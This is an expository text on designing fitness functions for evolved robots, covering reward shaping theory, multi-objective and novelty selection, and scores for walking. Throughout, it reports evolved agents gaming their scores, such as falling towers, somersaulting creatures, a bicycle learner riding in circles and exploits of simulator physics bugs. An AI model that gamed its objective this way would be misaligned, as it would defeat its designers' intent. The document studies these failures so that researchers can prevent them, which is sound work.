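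A very small weight therefore does almost no harm, but it may not help either. If no robot in the first generation moves, every score is w × activity, and the size of w makes no difference under roulette-wheel selection. If the robots slide a few centimetres at random, a weight of 0.01 adds the equivalent of at most one centimetre to a score, and chance determines which robots reproduce. A useful weight is large enough to outweigh these random differences but small enough to do little harm.

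Adding a helper term cannot displace the best solution if that solution also earns the highest possible score on the helper. Waypoints along a circuit come close to meeting this condition, because a robot that completes laps passes all of them. A reward for leg activity doesn't meet it, because the best walker isn't the robot that moves its legs the most.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, and there is a well-known theorem about it. A reinforcement learner receives a reward at each time step and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Designers often add extra rewards to guide it, a practice called reward shaping.

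Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because on every lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

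Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. (This Φ has nothing to do with the Khepera formula.) Moving from state s to state s′ then earns:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner marks down rewards for each step of delay. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to:

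[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, whatever route the learner took.

If γ is below 1, the term for the final state shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on. If γ is 1, the theorem assumes that every ride eventually ends in the same final state. In both cases the bonuses change the expected total from a given start by the same amount for every policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). The best policy therefore stays the best, and the ranking of all the others stays the same too. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a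 positive number, or adding a constant, is a separate and familiar exception.)

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the theorem with a path of four positions followed by a goal. Every move earns a reward of −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100, and there is no discounting. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each of the first three forward moves with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A detour is one step back and one step forward again.

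| Route | Original total | With a bonus for forward moves | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, each detour earns a net 1 point, so the learner can always raise its score by arriving later. With potentials, the step back loses 3 points, which cancels the bonus for the step forward. Every route's total is therefore exactly 9 points above its original total, and the straight route scores highest.

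The choice of potential affects only learning speed. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state would be the highest total reward the learner could still earn from there. Designers don't know that number before training, so they estimate it. For a task with several steps in a fixed order, such as collecting numbered flags, the estimate can depend on how many flags the learner has already collected.

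### What carries over to whole-trial scores

The theorem doesn't give evolution a term that helps the search without changing the goal. A fitness function usually adds up the steps of a fixed-length trial without discounting. The potential terms then add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), which can differ between robots because they finish in different places. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, this sum is the robot's progress towards the goal, which is the familiar tailored term for closeness. It therefore still favours the robot in the dead end behind the exit wall.

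The designer could prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every trial. If all the robots start from the same place, the term then adds the same amount, −Φ(start), to every controller's score. This preserves the ranking, but a term that is the same for every controller can't help selection. It can also weaken selection. Under roulette-wheel selection, two controllers with scores of 1 and 2 have chances of 33% and 67% of being selected. If both scores rise by 10, the chances become 48% and 52%.

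Reinforcement learning avoids this because the learner adjusts its behaviour after individual steps, before the bonuses have cancelled. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with the potentials built into its Q-values, its estimates of the reward each action will lead to. A standard evolutionary run has only controllers and their scores, so it has no such estimates to improve. Even in reinforcement learning, the guarantee covers only the ranking. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of the bonuses depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards.

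The lesson of the bicycle still applies, so a term that rewards progress at each step should also penalize moving back. If a walking robot's score adds up only its forward movements, the robot can keep earning points by rocking back and forth. Scoring the distance between its starting and final positions prevents this.

A helper term must change the ranking of some controllers to be useful to evolution. The designer can drop it after an early stage, as Filliat's group did, or keep it out of the fitness sum.

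### Selection without a single score

Multi-objective selection keeps the scores separate. One controller Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front.

In the leg-activity example, the walking robot is better on distance and the shaking robot on activity, so neither dominates and both are on the front. A robot that covers 1.5 m with an activity of 0.2 is worse than the walking robot on both, so it drops off the front. The best walker stays on the front no matter how high other robots score on activity, because no robot can dominate it without walking at least as far. When evolution ends, the designer can ignore activity and choose the robot that walked furthest.

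Running evolution many times with different weights can still miss some trade-offs between objectives. Suppose three behaviours score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another, but no choice of weights would select the balanced one. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. Trianni and López-Ibáñez acknowledge that this may matter little in practice, because Pareto fronts in evolutionary robotics often have a shape that avoids the problem.

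The approach was tested on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs per condition. Every condition used the same evolutionary algorithm and differed only in how it scored and selected controllers. The multi-objective version favoured controllers according to the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of controllers dominates.

In the maze-driving task, the single score was close to Floreano and Mondada's corridor formula. The multi-objective version had two objectives, one for fast, straight driving and one for distance from walls. Other versions used weighted sums of the two.

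Runs with the single score reached the region where both objectives are high more often than the multi-objective runs did. But their robots avoided walls by spinning quickly on the spot, always in the same direction, which trapped them in part of the circuit. None visited as much as 20% of the maze. The multi-objective runs produced some useless robots, including fast ones that ignored walls, but they also often produced slower wall-followers that explored the maze well.

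The weighted sums were very sensitive to the weight on speed. At 0.2, evolution got stuck on robots that only kept away from walls, and at 0.6 or 0.8 it mainly found robots that only drove fast. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 gave better scores, but across all five weights only a few robots explored well.

Neither version rewarded exploration, which Trianni and López-Ibáñez measured afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that separate objectives can help when the designer's formula misses the real goal, but it doesn't show that they are better when the formula is right. Trianni and López-Ibáñez could also have used the simulator to score the share of the maze each robot covered, but they restricted themselves to what a real robot could measure.

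In a flocking task, ten robots started at random positions inside a circle with a radius of 1 m. The two objectives were how far the group's centre moved and how close the robots were to that centre at the end. Robots that stay put already score well on closeness, so a search that uses a weighted sum of the objectives can get stuck on that behaviour. Some weighted-sum runs produced motionless groups even when movement had 80% of the weight. The multi-objective version found reasonably good flocks in every run. Its chance of reaching most combinations of scores was at least 60 percentage points higher than that of the equally weighted sum, equivalent to 12 more runs out of 20.

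Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons in an arena with a radius of 6 m. A beacon went off only when enough robots were within 25 cm of it at once. The main score was the share of beacons switched off, which is zero until robots cooperate. A helper score, meant to guide the search, was the average share of beacons that each robot visited. The two scores conflict to some extent, because a robot that visits beacons without waiting at them can't cooperate.

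When a beacon needed two robots, several runs that used only the main score stayed at zero for many generations, until a controller scored by chance. Adding the helper term made no substantial difference to final performance. When a beacon needed three robots, most runs without the helper term made almost no progress, while every run with it produced a suitable controller.

This is the clearest evidence of the three that a helper term can solve the bootstrap problem without replacing the goal. However, Trianni and López-Ibáñez only compared runs with and without the helper. They didn't try adding the visits to the main score with a weight, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the two separate.

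They don't recommend multiple objectives for every problem. When a good fitness function is available, a single score is more powerful because the whole population is selected on it. They expect the single score's advantage to fade over more generations, but they didn't test this. Each added objective also makes it harder for one controller to dominate another, and with enough objectives almost every controller is on the Pareto front. An earlier comparison of multiple objectives with weighted sums used a task in which a robot had to stay close to another robot while collecting objects. It found no significant difference in performance, but the weighted sums took more computing because each weight needed its own run.

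Critics object that the designer still has to choose one controller from the Pareto front, so the decision is still arbitrary. Trianni and López-Ibáñez call this a feeble argument, since the designer chooses among a few finished robots and can see the trade-offs. The maze example supports their view, because recognising a robot that explores well is much easier than guessing the weight that would produce it.

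### Rewarding robots for being different

The beacon helper required someone to realise that visiting beacons leads to cooperation. Behavioural diversity needs no such insight. For each controller x, the second objective is its average distance from the other members of the population:

diversity(x) = (1/N) × [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, y_N)]

Here d measures how differently two robots behaved. Comparing their networks would be less useful, because many different networks produce the same behaviour. Some measures of behaviour depend on knowledge of the task. Doncieux lists some that designers choose for a particular task, such as the robot's final position, and more general ones based on its whole trajectory. Final position suits a maze, where it shows which route the robot took, but it is of little use when the robot should return to its starting point.

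Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, selects for novelty and uses the task score only to recognise a solution. *Evolutionary Robotics* cites eleven publications as evidence that selecting for novelty gave better results than selecting for performance. It also reports a comparison by Mouret and Doncieux in which changing the selection pressure to keep a population from settling too early mattered much more than changing how the genotype encoded the network.

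These methods help most when the task score is deceptive or is the same for every robot in the first generation. One example is evolving robots that learn during their lifetime. Networks that learn are harder to discover and tune, so simple networks that can't learn do better at first, and a performance score selects against the ability the designer wants. Selecting for novelty can keep the early learners in the population.

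When the task score already leads to the solution, rewarding diversity helps less and diverts some of the selection pressure from the task. The eleven publications don't show how often that happens, because researchers who study novelty probably choose tasks on which they expect an ordinary score to fail.

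## Walking: rewarding distance, speed and direction

Walking is a good case for comparing fitness terms because the main goal is easy to measure. In *Evolutionary Machine Learning in Robotics*, Medvet, Nadizar and colleagues describe locomotion as the usual task for complex robots. The simplest score is the distance between the robot's starting and final positions. If every trial lasts equally long, average speed between those positions gives the same ranking of controllers.

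Karl Sims used a speed score to evolve the virtual creatures he published in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) counts these creatures among the field's most iconic products. Their bodies were rectangular blocks connected by joints, and evolution changed both the blocks and the network that drove the joints. Sims typically used populations of 300, let the best fifth survive each generation, and ran 50 to 100 generations. Each creature had about ten simulated seconds to move, and its score was its average speed over the ground. In separate runs, creatures evolved to pull themselves along like inchworms, hop, or rock themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

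Scores based only on distance also worked for physical robots. In 2000, Lipson and Pollack evolved bodies and neural controllers together in simulation, then manufactured the robots automatically. Earon and colleagues evolved gaits for a real hexapod, Kafka, on a treadmill, testing 30 controllers in each of 23 generations, about 690 trials in total. Zykov and colleagues evolved the gait settings of a pneumatic hexapod, also on the real robot. Nelson and colleagues class all three scores as aggregate.

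### What counts as distance

A designer who decides to reward distance still has to choose how to measure it. The table compares four imaginary robots.

| Robot | Start to finish | Farthest point from the start | Length of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks 1 m in a straight line | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Walks 1.5 m out and comes back | 0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Walks in circles 40 cm across | 0.38 m | 0.4 m | 3.0 m |
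| Rocks back and forth by 5 cm | 0 m | 0.05 m | 3.0 m |

Only the start-to-finish distance ranks the straight walker first. Path length ranks it last and cannot distinguish the other three robots. The farthest point favours the robot that came back, which may be reasonable, because that robot can clearly walk. Start-to-finish distance also depends on when the trial stops, so the circling robot could score anything from 0 to 0.4 m.

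Sims scored his swimming creatures by their farthest distance from the start, to favour straight swimming over circling. He also gave more weight to speed late in the trial, so that a creature could not score well with one push at the beginning.

Nelson's own group used a weighted sum of all three distances for a wheeled robot that had to move around without hitting things, and subtracted a penalty if the robot got permanently stuck. With equal weights, the straight walker in the table would come last with 3.0, behind the rocking robot with 3.05. This ranking matters less for a robot in a cluttered arena, which often has to turn back, but the sum would be a poor score for a gait.

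### The falling tower

The length of the trial matters because a body can cover some distance without walking. Suppose a creature is a rigid, uniform tower 2 m tall, so its centre starts 1 m above the ground. When the tower topples, its base stays in place and its centre ends up 1 m to one side. The table compares the tower with a creature that walks steadily at 5 cm per second.

| Length of trial | Tower | Walker |
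|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| 20 s | 1 m | 1 m |
| 60 s | 1 m | 3 m |

A tower of height h outscores a walker of speed v whenever the trial is shorter than h/(2v). Longer trials help, but they don't fully solve the problem if the body can evolve, because a 6 m tower would tie with the walker even after 60 seconds. Height is also much easier to evolve than walking, because each extra 10 cm of tower adds 5 cm to the score, while a useful step requires several joints to move together.

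The result also depends on which point of the body the designer tracks. The tower scores 1 m if the program tracks its centre, 2 m for its top and 0 m for its base.

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. To prevent this, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces before each trial until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go.

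Removing the friction keeps the creature from starting the trial with sideways speed left over from the fall. Ground without friction can only push straight up, so the tower's centre of mass drops vertically while its base slides out from under it. Macinnes and Di Paolo also let their machines settle before they started measuring.

A settling period can create a loophole if the motors are running. Cully and colleagues evolved a varied collection of fast gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, so that a damaged robot could later find one that still worked. They looked for the fastest gait for each combination of the proportions of time that the six feet touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground for the whole trial, but one evolved robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This counted because the program ignored the first few tenths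 of a second, when the robot was still getting into position. The loophole did no harm because the group wanted as many different gaits as possible. With a distance score, though, a robot could rear up during the unscored period and then gain distance by falling once scoring started.

Settling also removes only the first fall. A creature that can lift itself up during the trial can topple again, although doing so repeatedly is arguably a form of walking.

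Falling also helped creatures in contests. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims (1994) made pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube between them. Some creatures grew very tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved creatures to jump, and his correction opened another loophole. He first scored the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored how high the creature raised the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were very tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times better. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot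 off the ground and fell head first, so its foot rose high enough to score well without a jump.

Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krcah found a better score. One option is to measure how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. The tower would then score zero and the pole almost zero, but a creature that starts lying down would earn a score just by standing up.

### Energy from the simulator

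A falling tower would also cover ground in the real world, so the fault is in the score or the trial. Other exploits depend on errors in the simulated physics and would fail on a real robot. The table lists four that Lehman and colleagues describe.

| Experiment | What evolved | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimming creatures | Quick twitches of small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speed | The way the simulator calculated motion |
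| Sims's jumping creatures | Touching two of their own corners together, which threw them into the air | The collision code |
| Soft robots by Cheney and colleagues | Tiny bodies that vibrated across the floor | Damping on ground contact, the minimum body size and the simulator's time step |
| Robot soldiers in the video game *NERO* | A wiggle that carried them up vertical walls | A bug in the game engine |

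The swimming exploit came from Euler's method, a simple way to calculate motion. The program works out the forces at one moment, assumes that they stay constant for a short time step, moves everything accordingly and repeats. If the forces change during the step, the result is slightly wrong. For a weight on a spring, the error adds energy, and each step multiplies the total energy by

1 + (ωh)²

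where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. A weight that swings five times a second ends each second with about 2.7 times the energy it had at the start of that second. A simulator like this can look accurate for ordinary movement and still reward rapid twitching. Sims moved to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary.

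The soft robots benefited from a simulator feature meant to save computing time. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. In a single long step, the bottom cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with an upward force. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground.

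Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with an off-the-shelf physics engine, and reported deficiencies in such engines in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of outtakes in which his creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

These stories show that such exploits occur, but they are poor evidence of how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from about 90 submissions, so reports of creatures that simply learned to walk would not have qualified. Still, the group thinks the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

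Evolving on hardware rules out simulator errors, but robots can still gain distance by falling forward. The robots of Earon and Zykov had fixed bodies, so they could not evolve to be taller and fall farther. Their size limited how much distance they could gain from a single lunge, and that gain becomes unimportant in a long enough trial.

### Speed multiplied by heading

Net distance favours straight walking less than one might expect. Suppose a robot walks at a constant speed along an arc of a circle and turns through a total angle φ, in radians. The ratio of its net distance to the length of its path is

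sin(φ/2) / (φ/2)

A robot that turns through 90° during the trial therefore scores 90% as much as one that walks straight at the same speed, and it scores higher than the straight walker if it is 12% faster.

A designer can correct this by multiplying speed by a factor that falls as the robot turns:

F = v × D(θ)

Here v is the robot's average speed over the trial, and D depends on how much its heading changed. In this illustration, D falls linearly from 1 for no turn to 0 for a half turn.

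| Total turn | Net distance, as a share of the path | With the heading factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 180° | 0.64 | 0 |

With this factor, a robot that turns through 90° would have to walk more than twice as fast as the straight one to win.

Wolff and Nordin used a score of this form for ElVINA, a two-legged robot built from hobby servos, and Hornby and colleagues used one for the Sony AIBO. Their formulas for D were more complicated than this example, but both rewarded gaits that turned the robot less. Nelson and colleagues class both scores as tailored.

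A practical advantage of this form is that the robot can take the measurements itself. ElVINA used its camera and infrared sensors, and the AIBO used the camera in its head, so neither needed the treadmill or overhead tracking that an external distance score might require. The AIBO used its camera images only to calculate the score, and its evolved gait did not respond to them.

Both groups evolved settings for a gait instead of a whole controller. Wolff and Nordin evolved 12 settings, starting from a hand-written gait that already worked, so Nelson and colleagues regard the experiment as optimisation, not the evolution of walking from nothing. Starting with a working gait also avoided the bootstrap problem.

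A heading term does not by itself keep the robot on course. A robot that walks sideways never changes its heading, so D stays at 1. D is also 1 for a robot that turns left and then right by the same amount, if the program compares only its first and last headings. For the score to detect sideways walking, the designer has to define which direction counts as forward.

### Forward distance and drift

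Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *EvoRobogami*, give forward movement and sideways drift separate terms. They evolved the bodies of simulated robots with two to six legs, using a fixed rule for how the legs moved. The score was:

F = Δx − 0.5 × |Δy|

Δx is the distance the robot moved forward by the end of the trial, and Δy is how far it moved to the side. A robot that ends up 10° off course scores about 10% less than if it had walked straight. If the score were Δx alone, it would lose only 1.5%. Like the square root in the Khepera formula, the drift term keeps rewarding small corrections in robots that already walk nearly straight.

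The drift penalty can hinder evolution in early generations. A robot that walks more than about 63° off course gets a negative score, which is worse than standing still. If all the robots moved mostly sideways, selection would favour the ones that moved least, even though the others might have needed only a change of direction.

Each trial lasted 30 simulated seconds. It began with the foot of the robot's longest leg 2 cm above the ground and had no long settling period. By the tower calculation, a uniform robot 1 m tall could gain as much by toppling forward as by walking at 1.7 cm per second for the whole trial. If a robot fell off the edge of the terrain, the trial ended and the program scored its last position.

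Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, used a more elaborate score for modular robots, which consist of standard blocks and motorised joints. Let d be the straight-line distance from start to finish, L the length of the path, and δ the angle between the robot's overall direction of travel and the target direction. The score has three parts:

E1 = d × cos δ, the distance covered in the right direction

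E2 = d × tan δ, a measure of how far the robot ended up from the intended line

E3 = d / L, which is 1 for a perfectly straight path and smaller for a winding one

F = E3 × [E1 / (δ + 1) − w × E2]

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The formula penalises the same deviation twice, by dividing E1 by δ + 1 and by subtracting E2. The paper prints a cotangent in E1, which would be infinite for a robot that walked exactly straight, so Lan and colleagues almost certainly meant the cosine. They also add a tiny constant to L to avoid dividing by zero.

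The table compares five robots that all finish 2 m from where they started. δ is assumed to be in radians, and w is set to 0.5 for illustration.

| Robot | Net distance | Huang's score | Lan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches the same point by a winding 2.5 m path | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Walks straight, 30° off course | 2 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| Walks straight, 60° off course | 2 | 0.13 | −1.24 |
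| Walks straight, 100° off course | 2 | −1.33 | 5.54 |

The last row shows a flaw in the printed formula. Just beyond 90° the tangent is large and negative, so subtracting E2 adds a large bonus, and a robot that walks sideways and slightly backwards would score higher than one that walks straight ahead. Using the actual distance from the intended line, d × sin δ, would give the sideways robot about −1.1 instead. Lan's robots did learn to walk forward, so the program may have handled these angles differently, or the search may never have reached them.

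A smaller problem is that multiplying by E3, which is meant to reward straight walking, rewards wandering when the rest of the score is negative. The robot that walks 60° off course would improve its score from −1.24 to −0.62 if it reached the same point by a winding path of 4 m.

The path length L also depends on how often the program records the robot's position. Suppose a robot moves 5 cm forward with each step while its body sways 2 cm from one side to the other. If the program records its position once per step, L is about 8% more than the straight-line distance. If it records only every second step, the sway does not show up in L. Designers who include path length in a score should therefore keep the recording rate fixed so that they can compare scores between experiments.

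Lan and colleagues trained three robots, called the spider, the gecko and the baby, which was the offspring of the other two. The learning method began with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores to choose the next controller to test, and switched to an evolutionary algorithm after 300 trials. Each robot had 1,500 simulated trials of 60 seconds, which took about an hour to run. On a real robot, the same trials would have taken 25 hours of walking, or several days with repairs, charging and repositioning.

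The score rewarded only walking straight ahead, but the robots could also steer, using a rule that Lan and colleagues wrote by hand to weaken the joints on the side nearest the target. In tests on the real machines, all three approached targets to the left, in the centre and to the right, and followed a small wheeled robot that changed direction. The spider zigzagged because its midline runs over two of its limbs. A straight-line term like E3 penalises such a body for swaying even if it reaches the target.

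All these scores reward moving forward at every stage, even when it is the wrong thing to do. Medvet and colleagues describe an experiment by Conti and colleagues in which a simulated humanoid had to walk with an obstacle directly in front of its starting point. Forward distance is deceptive there, as closeness to the exit is in a maze. Methods that kept a varied collection of good controllers produced robots that got past the obstacle.

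## Walking: adding energy, stability and smoothness

A fitness function that measures only distance gives a smooth gait the same score as one that lurches, scrapes the robot's belly and strains its motors, if both cover the same distance. Sony's engineers had this problem with the prototype of the AIBO robot dog, which they scored on speed and straightness. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) reports that the best of the first 30 random pacing gaits moved at almost 5 m per minute, about as fast as a crawl the laboratory had written by hand, but the robot stuttered, bounced on the spot and kept turning. On the consumer version, the robot dragged its feet along the carpet in most of the early gaits.

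A distance score discourages such faults only if they slow the robot down before the trial ends. Dragging its belly usually slows a robot, so evolution may eventually remove that fault. Motor overload often goes unpenalized because an overloaded motor can take minutes to overheat, and the Sony trials lasted seven seconds. Designers therefore add fitness terms for how the robot moves, or rules about falling.

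### What the extra terms measure

| Term | Usual measurement | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | energy used ÷ (weight × distance) | wasteful gaits |
| Motor overcurrent | how often commands demand more current than the motors can take | legs that push against each other |
| Body tilt | how far the body leans sideways or forwards | lurching |
| Static stability | whether the centre of gravity is above the area between the supporting feet | gaits that would topple if the robot froze |
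| Vertical movement | spread of the torso's height during the trial | bouncing |
| Ground contact | how often any part except a foot touches the floor | crawling and belly-dragging |
| Smoothness | squared change in each motor command from one time step to the next | jerky movement |

Cost of transport is the energy a robot spends to carry its own weight over a distance:

cost of transport = E / (W × d)

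Cost of transport, E/(Wd), has no units when energy E is in joules, weight W in newtons and distance d in metres, so designers can use it to compare robots of different sizes. Suppose a robot weighing 20 newtons (about 2 kg) draws 8 watts just to stand, and walking at v metres per second adds 200v² watts. At 0.1 m/s it uses 100 joules per metre, which is a cost of transport of 5. This falls to 4 at 0.2 m/s and rises back to 5 at 0.4 m/s. Selecting for distance alone would favour the fastest speed the motors allow, while selecting for cost of transport alone would favour 0.2 m/s.

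Dividing energy by distance stops a motionless robot from scoring well, because using any energy without moving gives an infinite result. The falling tower from the previous section still gets the best possible score, zero, because it covers ground with its motors off.

Mechanical power is torque multiplied by joint speed, so a simulated robot scored on mechanical energy gets no energy penalty for its legs while it holds a deep crouch. A real motor, however, draws current the whole time it holds up a load. The square of the torque is a better guide to how hot the motors will get.

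The smoothness term squares each change in angle to distinguish gradual movements from abrupt ones. If a leg swings 40° forward and 40° back in 20 steps of 4°, the squared changes add up to 320. If it makes each 40° swing in a single step, they add up to 3,200. Without the squaring, both totals would be 80.

A robot that stands still gets a perfect score on every term in the table except cost of transport, so the other terms are hard to weight.

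### Scoring a fall

Many designers end a trial when the robot falls. This saves time, since a randomly generated two-legged robot may fall within a second or two, but the designer still has to decide how to score a robot that fell.

One option is to let a robot that falls keep the distance it has covered so far, but falling forward adds to that distance. If the trial ends when the centre of a rigid tower 2 m tall has dropped to 70% of its starting height, the centre has already moved 0.71 m sideways. Ending the trial at 90% cuts this to 0.44 m, but a first generation of poor walkers may not get that far. The designer also needs to divide by the full planned length of the trial when scoring average speed. Otherwise, a robot that lunges half a metre and ends its trial after one second would average 0.5 m/s and beat one that walks at 0.2 m/s for half a minute.

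Hornby and colleagues scored any trial with a fall as zero. The robot detected the fall with its accelerometers, got up using a hand-written routine and tried the next gait. A gait's fitness was its average score over three trials, which softens the penalty for falling. A gait that moves at 10 m per minute and falls in one trial out of three averages 6.7, which beats a gait that never falls and moves at 6. Counting only the worst trial, as Harvey's group did with their camera robot, would give the risky gait a fitness of zero.

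Luck also affects scores, since a gait with a one in three chance of falling in each trial gets through three trials without a fall about 30% of the time. The Sony program limited the effect of lucky scores by retesting a gait once it had served as a parent four times.

Scoring a fall as zero can also cause the bootstrap problem. For the pacing gait, in which the two legs on one side swing together, Hornby's group had to generate 84 random gaits to find 30 that stayed upright. The program discarded the rest before evolution began.

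A height limit has a further side effect, because it rules out every low gait, including a crawl that works perfectly well.

### Gomi and Ide's product

Gomi and Ide (1998), in *Evolution of gaits of a legged robot*, evolved gaits from scratch on a physical robot. Each generation had 50 controllers, which took turns on the same machine. Nelson and colleagues summarise the score as:

F = strides × (1 − overcurrent) × balance × (1 − belly contact)

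Strides counts the cycles of leg movement. Overcurrent measures commands that require more current than the leg motors can handle, balance measures how level the body stays, and belly contact counts how often the body sinks low enough to scrape the floor. Nelson and colleagues call this function one of the most complicated in the literature on legged robots. They also call the robot a hexapod, but it probably had eight legs, because other researchers who evolved walking robots describe it as an octopod.

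The values in this table are invented, with overcurrent and belly contact scaled from 0 to 1.

| Robot | Strides | Overcurrent | Balance | Belly contact | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lies on its belly and waves its legs | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legs push against each other | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Lurches forward | 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Steps evenly on the spot | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 16.2 |
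| Walks | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 16.2 |

The last two rows are the weak point. No factor measures distance, so in this summary a robot that marches on the spot scores as well as one that walks, like the "dancers" that Floreano and Urzelai expected from their hypothetical f2. Yet Gomi and Ide's robot evolved efficient gaits within 50 generations, or at most 2,500 trials. Each factor combines several measurements, so the strides factor may have counted only leg movements that push the robot along. Gomi and Ide write that they designed the function to favour the early appearance of coordinated leg movements for efficient forward motion. Friction may also have helped, because a leg that swings forward in the air and back along the floor will almost inevitably move the body.

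When the fitness terms are multiplied together, the belly-contact factor should fall in proportion to how often the body scrapes the floor. A robot that scrapes on nine steps out of ten should get 0.1, so that selection can favour it over one that never gets up. If any scrape made the factor zero and no random controller could lift the body, the whole first generation would score zero. The designer also has to cap the overcurrent and belly-contact counts at 1 before subtracting them from 1. If both counts were 2, their factors would each be −1, and multiplying them would give a positive score.

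### A biped that loses points for sinking

In 2004, Adrian Boeing, Stephen Hanham and Thomas Bräunl described a two-legged robot whose controller they evolved in simulation. They scored each controller on the distance the robot covered minus the distance its torso sank. Both quantities are lengths, so the formula needs no explicit weight. It still weights them equally, because a centimetre of lost height cancels a centimetre of progress.

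That happens to be about the right price for a fall. Suppose the torso starts at height h and the robot topples forward stiffly from its ankles. At an angle θ from the vertical, the torso has moved forward by h × sin θ and sunk by h × (1 − cos θ), so the score is:

F = h × (sin θ + cos θ − 1)

When the robot is flat on the floor, θ is 90° and the score is 0, the same as for standing still, so the falling tower that scored a metre on distance alone would score nothing. However, the score peaks at 0.41h when the robot has leaned 45°. If the trial ended at that point, a robot that stands with its torso 30 cm up would score 12 cm for falling. Ending the trial at a fall can therefore reward falling despite the torso term, unless the program scores a fallen robot as if it had hit the floor.

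The torso-height term has much less influence on a robot that can already walk. One that walks 2 m with its torso 10 cm too low scores 1.9, more than an upright robot that walks 1.8 m. Distance grows with every step while the torso can sink only once, so the longer the trial, the less posture affects the score. If the program compares only the starting and final heights, bouncing goes unpenalized. A penalty at every time step, such as one for body tilt, stays important however long the robot walks.

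### Sums, products and the choice of weights

Suppose distance ranges from 0 to 10 and balance from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores of three gaits and a motionless robot, calculated as the product of distance and balance and as two sums that weight balance differently.

| Gait | Distance | Balance | Distance × balance | Distance + 5 × balance | Distance + 10 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
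| A: fast and lurching | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| B: slower and steady | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| C: slower and unsteady | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The product ranks B first. The sum prefers A when the weight is 5 and B when it is 10, and the order flips at about 7.1. But at a weight of 10, the motionless robot scores 10 and beats gait C, which at least walks. In general, standing still beats a gait with distance d and balance b whenever

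w × (1 − b) > d

For gait C this happens above a weight of about 8.3. A weight between 7.1 and 8.3 would therefore rank B first and the motionless robot last, but a designer could find this range only after seeing the gaits.

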